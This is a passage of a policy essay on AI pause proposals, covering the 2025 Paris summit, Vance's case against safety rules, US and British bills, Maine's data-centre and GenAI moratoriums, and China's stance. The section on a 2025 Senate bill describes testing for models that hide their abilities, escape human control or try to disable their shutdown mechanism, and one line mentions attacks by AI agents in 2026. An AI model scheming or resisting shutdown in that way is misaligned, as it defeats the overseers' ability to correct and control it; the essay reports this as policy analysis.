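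Macron and Vance therefore disagreed about whether rules help or hinder an industry, not about whether laboratories should stop training larger models. Both wanted development to go faster. Vance did not stay for the next speech, in which von der Leyen said that the AI race was "far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs".

Her optimism shows that a country that is behind can use the competitiveness argument as easily as one that is ahead. American officials feared that a pause would make them lose their lead, while Europeans who hoped to catch up had reason to worry that a joint pause might keep Europe behind for as long as it lasted. An international halt would have to satisfy both groups.

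### What the signatories promised

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final declaration, including China, India and France. They pledged to widen access to AI, seek good effects on jobs, make AI environmentally sustainable and cooperate on governing it. The practical measures were modest: a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and further discussion of its energy use.

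The signatories addressed safety mainly in a list of adjectives, saying AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". CSIS judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, a slight overstatement since the word "safe" remained. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, more accurately found no substantial commitments on safety.

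At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024 after the Bletchley declaration, leading companies promised to write safety frameworks and set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Governments expected to take up those thresholds in Paris. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the Paris summit was supposed to build on these promises but "ignored them entirely".

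| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration, as CSIS counted them | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | Shared responsibility for reducing the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 | Companies to publish safety frameworks and risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; no substantial commitments |

The size of the meeting probably caused some of this dilution. The British had capped theirs at 100 people from 30 countries, while the French invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which CSIS thought made consensus much harder. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Davies that drafting with so many governments often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". But the French had also renamed the summit and centred it on innovation and investment, so a smaller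 gathering in Paris might not have said much more about severe risk.

### Two governments that did not sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), and denied that it was following Washington.

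Five months later Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the two objections almost word for word in a written answer to a House of Lords question from Lord Effingham about the decision (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". She did not say what wording about security would have been enough.

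Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign was nearly the opposite of Vance's position, because ministers wanted the declaration to say more about a serious danger. Not everyone accepted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas said the refusal appeared to reflect both a strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it would help companies work with American partners.

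The government's stated reason could still have been sincere. Twycross's point about the sustainability agreement makes it less likely that Britain shared the reported American dislike of environmental language. But if the government found the text too weak on security, it could have signed and pressed for something stronger, as governments often do with vague declarations. Its decision not to sign, alongside the United States, suggests that it gave some weight to good relations with Washington.

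The American government gave no specific reason, as Davies noted, and second-hand accounts differ. CSIS reported objections to multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The EPC reported objections to references to existential risk and environmental impact, and to a role for the United Nations. The two accounts agree on the environment and broadly on international bodies. Only the EPC mentioned existential risk, which is a surprising objection because critics attacked the declaration for neglecting severe dangers. The Americans may have been objecting to an earlier draft.

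The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also called on countries not to sign the declaration, because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Davies that this weakness "led countries not to sign". That fits the British explanation but not Vance's speech, in which he asked governments to worry less. The French tried to play down the declaration's importance once the two refusals were known, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*.

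### The case for treating delay as the danger

Vance's speech provides material for a better argument than the phrase "hand-wringing" suggests. The argument is that people would forgo AI's benefits, rules would favour certain firms, and being ahead brings security.

Take the benefits first. The competitiveness argument of 2023 weighed *p* × *L*, the probability that China continues times the damage to American security if it does, against *S*, the safety that the pause buys. Vance's argument adds a term. Let *B* be the value of the benefits that a pause would delay or prevent. The pause is then a mistake whenever

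*p* × *L* + *B* > *S*.

If China could be trusted to stop, *p* would fall to zero and the first term would vanish, but *B* would remain. So a sign that China would pause too, which Senator Rounds had wanted in 2023, would not be enough to persuade someone who thinks as Vance does. Even a perfectly enforced worldwide pause would have to add enough safety to outweigh what the world lost in medicine, productivity and growth.

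The size of *B* depends on the kind of stop. A six-month pause mostly delays benefits by six months. That loss is limited but real, since some patients would miss a treatment that came too late for them. Vance tended to speak as though restraint meant losing the technology altogether, which is closer to the truth for a halt with no end date. It could also be true of a short pause if investors came to expect more pauses. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States, but investors may not finance a data centre that the government might order to stand idle.

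*B* also covers only what the forbidden models would have added. Von der Leyen told the same audience that the key sectors of Europe's economy had only just begun to adopt AI. If so, Europeans could have gained a great deal from using existing models in factories and hospitals, which a pause on larger models would have allowed.

The second part of the case concerns large firms. Vance said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively very often already have an advantage in the market. He argued that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules are for. The question is sensible because a company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a start-up. Vance said that some small firms had blocked European users to avoid the GDPR. Brundage thought some safety regulation was less onerous than its opponents believed, but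 he agreed that governments should be wary of industry capture.

The argument about capture is strongest against licences of the sort that Sam Altman supported in the Senate in May 2023, when OpenAI already had GPT-4 on the market. Josh Hawley raised the same worry then. The argument is weaker against the pause, which Altman opposed. A pause above the level of GPT-4 would have left "the startups and the grad students", whom Vance promised to protect, free to continue. It might still have favoured incumbents, since OpenAI could have kept selling the best model in the world while its challengers were forbidden to build a better one. But the incumbents did not ask for that protection, and several of the people who wanted more attention to safety in Paris were academics or worked for nonprofits.

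Vance's security argument was broader than the Pentagon's had been in 2023. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, spy on people and spread propaganda. He added that they sold subsidised technology abroad, and that a country that bought it was "chaining" itself to a master who would seize its information infrastructure. On this view, the United States needs to have the best model and to get other countries to build on American systems, and a rival can use any delay to sign up customers who may be hard to win back. The worry was immediate because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model weeks earlier.

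Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of this but thought Vance's priorities were wrong. In his statement on the summit, he wanted governments to give more attention to keeping democracies in the lead, to the risks of AI, and to the economic disruption it would bring. Someone can therefore value a lead and also believe that safety deserves urgent attention, perhaps because a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Vance treated time that a government spends on one as time lost to the other, but gave no reason why the two must compete.

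### "Science fiction"

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and urged governments not to repeat the mistake at the next one. Yoshua Bengio made the same complaint, telling reporters that AI posed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

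Bengio had a particular reason to be disappointed, because the organisers relegated the report he had coordinated to a side event. The first International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts reviewed the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, had come out a week before the summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, added that the organisers gave companies no place in the programme to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

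According to CSIS, many of those companies had kept their promise, but none presented its framework in Paris. They showed off new products instead. The summit looks less damaging than its harshest critics thought, because work on safety continued without it. The companies' choice also shows that they expected to gain little by talking about safety there.

The critics wanted different things. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told Davies that the declaration neglected "real-world risks and harms" and the obstacles poorer countries face in getting computing power. Leaders could have met Leslie's objections without mentioning AGI, which was Amodei's main concern. Galissaire said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

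Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, replied that safety was still one of its five themes, alongside AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. She had left the possibility of AI escaping human control off the agenda because, she said, there was "no evidence of that risk today". She said the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", soon after tools like ChatGPT had caught the public's imagination.

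Bouverot was right that a summit on AI should cover more than catastrophe. Governments that had come for help with jobs or computing power could reasonably have resented another meeting about extinction. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, thought the right conversations were happening even if the official programme made little progress. Bouverot's claim about evidence is weaker. The people best placed to assess it had just published a long report, and she could have put them on the main stage and let the delegates judge. The absence of an accident is also poor evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. After the attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, an organiser would have found it much harder to leave catastrophic risk off the agenda.

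A commentary in Tech Policy Press went further than Bouverot and traced the whole idea of "AI safety" in government to the pause letter. On this account, officials in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears that sounded like science fiction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently flexible phrase. The account has some merit, because the Biden White House said much about safe products and little about loss of control. But in Britain the phrase had a definite meaning by 2025, because the government's institute was testing models for particular abilities.

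### After the change of tone

The most obvious change from 2023 was in what officials felt they had to say about safety. That year, even those who rejected a pause, such as Senator Blumenthal, insisted on safeguards. Vance mentioned safety mainly to say that it was receiving too much attention. Days after the summit, Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name, and CSIS reported rumours in Paris that the American institute would do the same.

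Governments kept more of their AI oversight than one would expect from the speeches. Britain's institute continued to test models, and the EU still had the AI Act, although von der Leyen had promised to make it easier for companies. The largest loss was the American reporting requirement, which ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Vance proposed no replacement. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. In 2023, Jason Matheny had seen the risk of theft as the best argument for a pause, but Vance did not suggest that laboratories should slow down until their models were secure.

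None of these governments had ever asked for a pause, so there was little to change in their positions on one. But the reasons officials gave in 2023 had left some room for a later halt if testers found a dangerous model or China offered to stop too. Vance told the delegates in Paris that choosing "to hold ourselves back" would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He named no discovery or Chinese concession that would justify that choice.

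## Officials who favoured a halt

Some legislators wanted the state to be able to stop an AI system, but hardly any asked for the pause letter's six-month halt to training. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing and later compulsory testing, while Bernie Sanders wanted to halt data centre construction. British parliamentarians backed binding rules on the most powerful models, and some wanted an international ban on superintelligence. Maine ordered a six-month halt in 2023, but only for its own staff.

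### The case for stopping first

The strongest reason to stop early is that some harms may be irreversible. When Lord Hunt proposed an international moratorium in January 2026, he quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". In the same debate, recorded in Hansard, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger said that even a 1 per cent risk "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry".

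The expected safety benefit of a pause, *S*, can be very large if the harm is irreversible, but it also depends on how much a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe. If *q* is that probability without a pause, *r* the probability with one, and *D* the damage, then *S* = (*q* − *r*) × *D*. Strasburger put *q* between 5 and 20 per cent, citing reviews of expert opinion, but neither he nor Hunt estimated *r*. Lord Markham accepted that a risk of about 10 per cent was "pretty significant" but still opposed a one-sided moratorium because he thought somebody worse would build the system instead.

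Supporters of a halt also argued that companies could not stop alone. Hunt said each company felt compelled to move faster because its competitors were doing the same. Sanders argued similarly in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These offers committed the two men to little, since they depended on others stopping or slowing down too. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 suggests that a company can stop briefly by itself, but a long halt probably needs governments.

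Governments already require companies to get a regulator's approval before they sell a new drug or build a nuclear reactor. Sanders borrowed the language of drug regulation when he proposed that officials check that AI products are "safe and effective". The two precedents support different policies. A drug company may make a compound and test it on volunteers, under supervision, before it has permission to sell it. The equivalent rule for AI would allow a company to train a model but block its release until a regulator approves it. A reactor company needs permission before it starts building, which is closer to a rule against starting a training run without permission. The reactor model better suits those who think the danger begins in the laboratory.

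Opponents can reply that AI is harder to define and inspect than drugs or reactors. A drug is a particular compound taken at a stated dose for a stated disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Even CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose director had suggested that the government might need an agency to license AI software, noted that officials would first have to define the key elements. Markham raised the problem of inspection. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can observe, and he thought superintelligent AI would need far fewer resources and be "much easier to hide".

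That may become true if training gets much cheaper, but it is less convincing while companies train their leading models in enormous data centres. A typical one uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The problem of definition is harder, and legislators who wanted to restrain AI dealt with it in quite different ways.

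### A licence that a regulator can refuse

In May 2023 Blumenthal said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". On 8 September he and Hawley announced a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license AI developers. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The body would also have had the power to conduct audits, and people could have sued companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, as Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains.

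The senators wanted companies to obtain a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition (quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models*, 2023). This was broader than the pause letter, whose signatories wanted to stop only systems more powerful than GPT-4. It was no more precise, because a company could not tell from an example whether its next model was sophisticated enough to count.

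A licence that can be refused is a conditional halt for the company that is refused. Suppose OpenAI had applied to train a successor to GPT-4, and the regulator had refused until the company could protect the model from thieves. OpenAI would have had to stop until it met that safety condition, but a competitor with better security could have carried on. A general halt would have stopped both companies, however careful they were. Blumenthal could therefore support a licence without contradicting what he had said in May.

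The distinction disappears if no company can meet the condition. A regulator that demanded proof that a model was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the pause letter's standard, might have had to refuse every application. The framework's effect therefore depended on what a company had to show, and whether it had to show it before training or only before release. The senators left these details to the legislation they hoped to write.

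### A compulsory test with no pass mark

Two years later they introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in Biden's executive order. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, so the threshold might well fall behind the technology.

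Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also included a serious plan for inspection. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers, including anyone taking steps to start a training run above the threshold, would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The government would do the testing, which Biden's order had left to the companies. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, help a foreign adversary make weapons, or engage in "scheming behavior", such as hiding its abilities from its makers.

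A developer that did not take part in the tests could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires only participation. If testers found that a model tried to disable its shutdown mechanism, the company could still release it the next day, as long as it had supplied everything the department had requested. The bill would not stop any training run, and the company could also use the model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody.

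The Energy Department could therefore block a company for refusing to cooperate, but not for building something dangerous. This power is weaker than both the 2023 licence and a conditional halt.

The two senators seem to have intended the testing as a step towards stricter rules. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A commentator in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was already regulation in practice and would certainly become more active. Like Michelle Donelan in Britain, Hawley and Blumenthal wanted evidence before they wrote detailed rules, but unlike her they would have forced companies to provide it.

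The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed that referral as the bill's latest action.

### British parliamentarians and former officials

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026 it reported 125 supporters from several parties (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 2026). Supporters who sign its *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but they do not ask for a pause or a ban. A Labour MP could sign simply because they want the party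 to keep its manifesto commitment. The list also includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster.

ControlAI's proposals went much further. Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter, told the Lords that they included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, licences for advanced AI, and a requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment. Fewer politicians were willing to support such measures publicly, although more than 70 backed the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence.

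Some individual supporters called for a halt. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, wanted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence "until we know what we are dealing with and how to contain it", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by CARE, a British Christian charity. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, who sits outside the party groups, wanted a moratorium with "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations". The Bishop of Hereford would have kept a moratorium in place until developers could give machines wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and could shut them down safely, which is the only one of these conditions an inspector could test.

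Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree quickly when a threat is universal. He wrongly said every country had signed within two years; universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol is still a good example of governments restricting an industry worldwide, but that took too long to be a useful model for anybody who expects superintelligence within a few years.

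Many of the best-known supporters had already left government. Goldsmith had been an environment minister, Viscount Camrose minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton defence secretary. Browne said that superintelligence "would be the most perilous technological development" since people gained the ability to wage nuclear war. A former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post, signed the October 2025 statement calling for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence, although Pentagon officials had warned in 2023 that the United States would lose its lead if it paused for even six months.

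Former officials know what governments can do and no longer have to defend official policy, so their views deserve some weight. But they also don't have to win votes for a halt, define what it would cover or persuade China's government to agree. Their support suggests that people with national security experience can take the danger seriously, but it is weaker evidence of whether a serving minister could have acted on it.

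### Stopping the buildings

On 16 December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres, saying it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". He was probably the first member of Congress to call for one, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill that his office described as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

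That description is misleading, at least in the short term. The bill would forbid companies to build or upgrade AI data centres but would not restrict training in existing ones. A company could immediately use a newly finished data centre to train its largest model yet, or shift computers from serving customers to training. The bill would begin to limit training only when companies needed more computing power than they had. That might happen sooner than the title suggests, because the bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, so the ban on upgrades could well prevent companies from installing faster chips.

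A halt to data centre construction is much easier to define and inspect than a halt to training. Sanders's bill covers sites that develop or run AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with racks that are liquid-cooled or draw enough power. The Energy Department could send inspectors and issue subpoenas. But the power and cooling criteria could cover a data centre that does no AI work, and the bill would not stop even today's most dangerous training run if it took place in an existing building.

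The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- give local communities a veto over them
- deny them subsidies and make them provide union jobs

The moratorium would also last until Congress expressly ended it. No company could lift it by showing that its models were safe, and members who agreed on AI safety could still disagree about union jobs. The list helps explain the bill's appeal, since people can oppose a data centre over their electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums across the country.

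Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium by March 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that it would be a "surrender flag" to China. Sanders had tried to meet this objection by including in his proposal a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Siegel and Portuondo reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) that a moratorium was still "not on the table" when the House Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on data-centre legislation.

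Maine came closer in April 2026, when its legislature passed a bill to stop state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). The state House then voted 72 to 65 to override her, well short of the two-thirds needed (Budion, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, 2026).

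### Maine's pause on itself

Mills's administration had already paused its own use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On 21 June 2023 the state's technology office, MaineIT, prohibited executive agencies from adopting or using it for at least six months. *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023) cites risks to privacy and network security, along with bias, misinformation and malware. MaineIT admitted that the "complete risk" was unknown and wanted time to assess it and write rules. Agencies could request exceptions, and staff could keep using chatbots that MaineIT had already approved.

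Maine's pause applied the pause letter's reasoning on a very small scale, without most of the difficulties. The state controlled the network, could discipline the staff, and had no rival. It also gave up only the use of a product, while OpenAI and its competitors continued to train new ones. Maine's officials used the pause for its stated purpose, which Sam Altman and others had doubted the companies would know how to do, but the example does not show that a government could halt a frontier laboratory.

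Maine officials extended the six-month moratorium by three months, and the policy that formally superseded it is dated 19 July 2024, almost thirteen months after the original order. The Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* requires a person to review whatever the AI produces and bars staff from entering confidential information. Staff may use only the tools on an approved list, and only for the purposes listed there. All other uses remain prohibited.

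## Whether a pause would have handed the lead to China

American officials who refused a pause relied on two claims about China: that its laboratories would keep training AI models, and that they would then overtake the United States or come dangerously close. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still making the first claim on 8 September 2026, when he said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Senator Rounds had asked for evidence in 2023.

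### What Chinese officials said and did

Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who had signed the pause letter, and Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the meeting that safety was "the bottom line that must be upheld" and that people had to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also said that leading companies should avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences. This covered development as well as release, so it went further than what President Biden had told the four chief executives in May.

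Zhang did not say which technologies he meant or ask anyone to stop training. A government can want to be able to stop a machine and still intend to build it. In the same speech, he accused "a certain developed country" of maliciously obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony. He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions.

In October 2023 China launched its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a forum in Beijing. The initiative calls for testing based on levels of risk, AI that "always remains under human control", and discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The obvious target was the American chip controls, then a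 year old. The ministry did not propose a pause.

Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session of the Bletchley summit, and China signed the declaration. CGTN's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that his delegation said AI governance affects the fate of all humanity and asked that developing countries have more say. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu also attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. China was therefore willing to discuss frontier AI with its rivals, but the summit did not show whether it would stop development, since nobody there had to agree to halt anything.

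China's domestic rules are better evidence than its speeches because they bound its own companies. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 required providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials could inspect a service, demand an explanation of its training data and, in serious cases, order the provider to suspend it. British ministers had no comparable power over a chatbot, and the Biden White House had only voluntary commitments.

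But Article 2 exempts research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size without a security assessment if it kept the model private. Article 6 encourages independent innovation in algorithms and chips. The Chinese government was thus prepared to slow the release of AI for political reasons, but nothing in its rules suggested that it wanted to slow training. The Biden administration took roughly the same position, although the two governments had very different concerns.

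By 2025 Beijing was putting more emphasis on growth. On 26 July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which accompanied the conference, includes risk assessment and preparations for AI emergencies, but it also urges countries to build data centres faster and encourage "bold experimentation". A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to found the organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Its stated aims are cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". It might one day host talks about a halt, although its founders did not set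 it up for that purpose.

### Whether anyone proposed a joint pause

Chinese officials did not propose a joint pause in any of these speeches, rules or plans. The American officials who predicted that China would refuse one did not cite an offer that Beijing had turned down. Diplomats may have raised the idea privately, but on the public record nobody tested the prediction.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, and both acknowledged serious risks. The talks produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, the two governments agreed that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real restraint, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that it is a poor template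 because China is far less likely to accept limits on developing AI.

The closest thing to an offer came from American executives in September 2026. Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and said it would need China's cooperation. In the same essay, he asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Asked about this on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Los Angeles Times reported both responses in *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

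Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, concluded that both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing down. That is fair, but Guo's reply is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer on equal terms, because he was answering a proposal under which China would have slowed down while remaining short of chips. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, President Trump said before meeting Xi that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi's public remarks were about keeping AI under human control.

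Officials were probably right that China would have kept developing AI if the United States alone had paused. China's government had spent years promoting AI, and nothing it said suggests that it would have stopped too. Officials had much less basis for saying that China would refuse a joint pause.

### How large the American lead was

The second claim depends on the size of the lead, and the descriptions that officials and experts gave measure different things.

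The advantage General Nakasone called "tenuous" in 2023 was military, and the federal commission's ten-year forecast was about two whole countries. Neither statement is an estimate of how long a Chinese laboratory would have needed to match GPT-4, the gap a pause would have affected first.

DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, made it much harder to believe that the United States had a comfortable lead over China. R1 was both capable and cheap, but a model can cost little to run and still be well behind the frontier. Even matching the best American model on some tests does not show how soon a developer could match the next one. Officials could also draw opposite lessons from R1. Those who already opposed a pause could take it as evidence that the United States had no time to spare. Those who doubted the chip controls could argue that restraining China had not worked, while supporters could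 reply that the controls had been too loose.

In 2026 Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He did not estimate the gap in months. An Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times says that Chinese models are often cheaper than advanced American ones and "by some measures" just as capable. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory may match its rivals on the tests it publishes and still be behind on harder work.

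A researcher can convert such comparisons into months by measuring the time between the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach a given score. The result depends on the test and leaves out models that companies have trained but not released.

Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) explains that Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and adapt, whereas OpenAI offers the models behind ChatGPT only through its own paid service. People therefore sometimes mistake the gap between the best open model and the best closed one for China's lag. That gap compares two ways of releasing a model, and leaves out closed Chinese models and open American ones.

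### What a six-month pause would have cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing figures. (The letters have different meanings here from those in the earlier inequalities.) Let *L* be the American lead in months, meaning the time Chinese laboratories would need, at their usual speed, to match the best American model. Let *p* be the length of an American pause in months, and *s* the speed at which the Chinese laboratories move during it, as a fraction of their usual speed. They cover *s* × *p* months of the distance while the Americans stand still, so the lead left at the end is

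*L* − *s* × *p*.

The table gives the result, in months, for a six-month pause. A minus sign means China has moved ahead. The inputs are illustrative.

| Lead before the pause | Half speed (*s* = 0.5) | Usual speed (*s* = 1) | Double speed (*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 months | 1 | −2 | −8 |

A six-month pause would have put the United States behind China if the US lead was four months and China had continued at its usual pace. If the lead was twelve months, China would have had to double its pace during the pause to catch up. Officials therefore had good reason to call the pause dangerous only if they believed the lead was short.

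Officials rarely stated these inputs, but some of their remarks imply them. Rounds said that a six-month pause could leave the country at a disadvantage of six months to a year, which implies an *s* between 1 and 2. Senator Blumenthal's "the world won't wait" and Bessent's remark in 2026 both imply an *s* of about 1, but neither man said how large the lead was. Nakasone and Shyam Sankar seem to have assumed that the lead, *L*, was small. Jason Matheny, who wanted to delay China's access to computing power, was in effect proposing to lower *s*.

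The length of the pause matters as much as the other two inputs. The lead runs out after *L* ÷ *s* months, so a twelve-month lead lasts one year if China keeps progressing at its usual speed and two years at half that speed. An open-ended halt in the United States alone, however strong its safety case, would eventually erase any lead as long as China kept progressing at all. The objection that a pause would hand China the lead is therefore much stronger against PauseAI's demand, if only one country met it, than against the six-month pause officials were asked about.

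If Chinese laboratories were behind, as American officials believed, even a joint pause would have let them narrow the gap, because they could have complied and still trained models up to the level of GPT-4. If they were four months behind and kept up their usual speed, they would have caught up after four months and then had to stop. Had China ignored the six-month pause, they would have ended it two months ahead. If they were twelve months behind, the United States would have kept a six-month lead whether or not China joined.

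Under an agreement that China honoured, its companies could therefore have caught up with the United States but not overtaken it. That gave American officials a reason to dislike even a perfectly observed pause, and Beijing a reason to accept one, since its companies would have given up nothing until they caught up. This possibility, which nobody at the 2023 hearings considered, makes the confident predictions that China would refuse look less reliable.

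### What the chip controls changed

Export controls work mainly by slowing Chinese laboratories, which take longer to train large models when they cannot buy enough advanced chips. The stronger the controls, the less ground the United States loses by pausing alone. On this reasoning, an official who thought the controls were working should have been less worried about a short pause.

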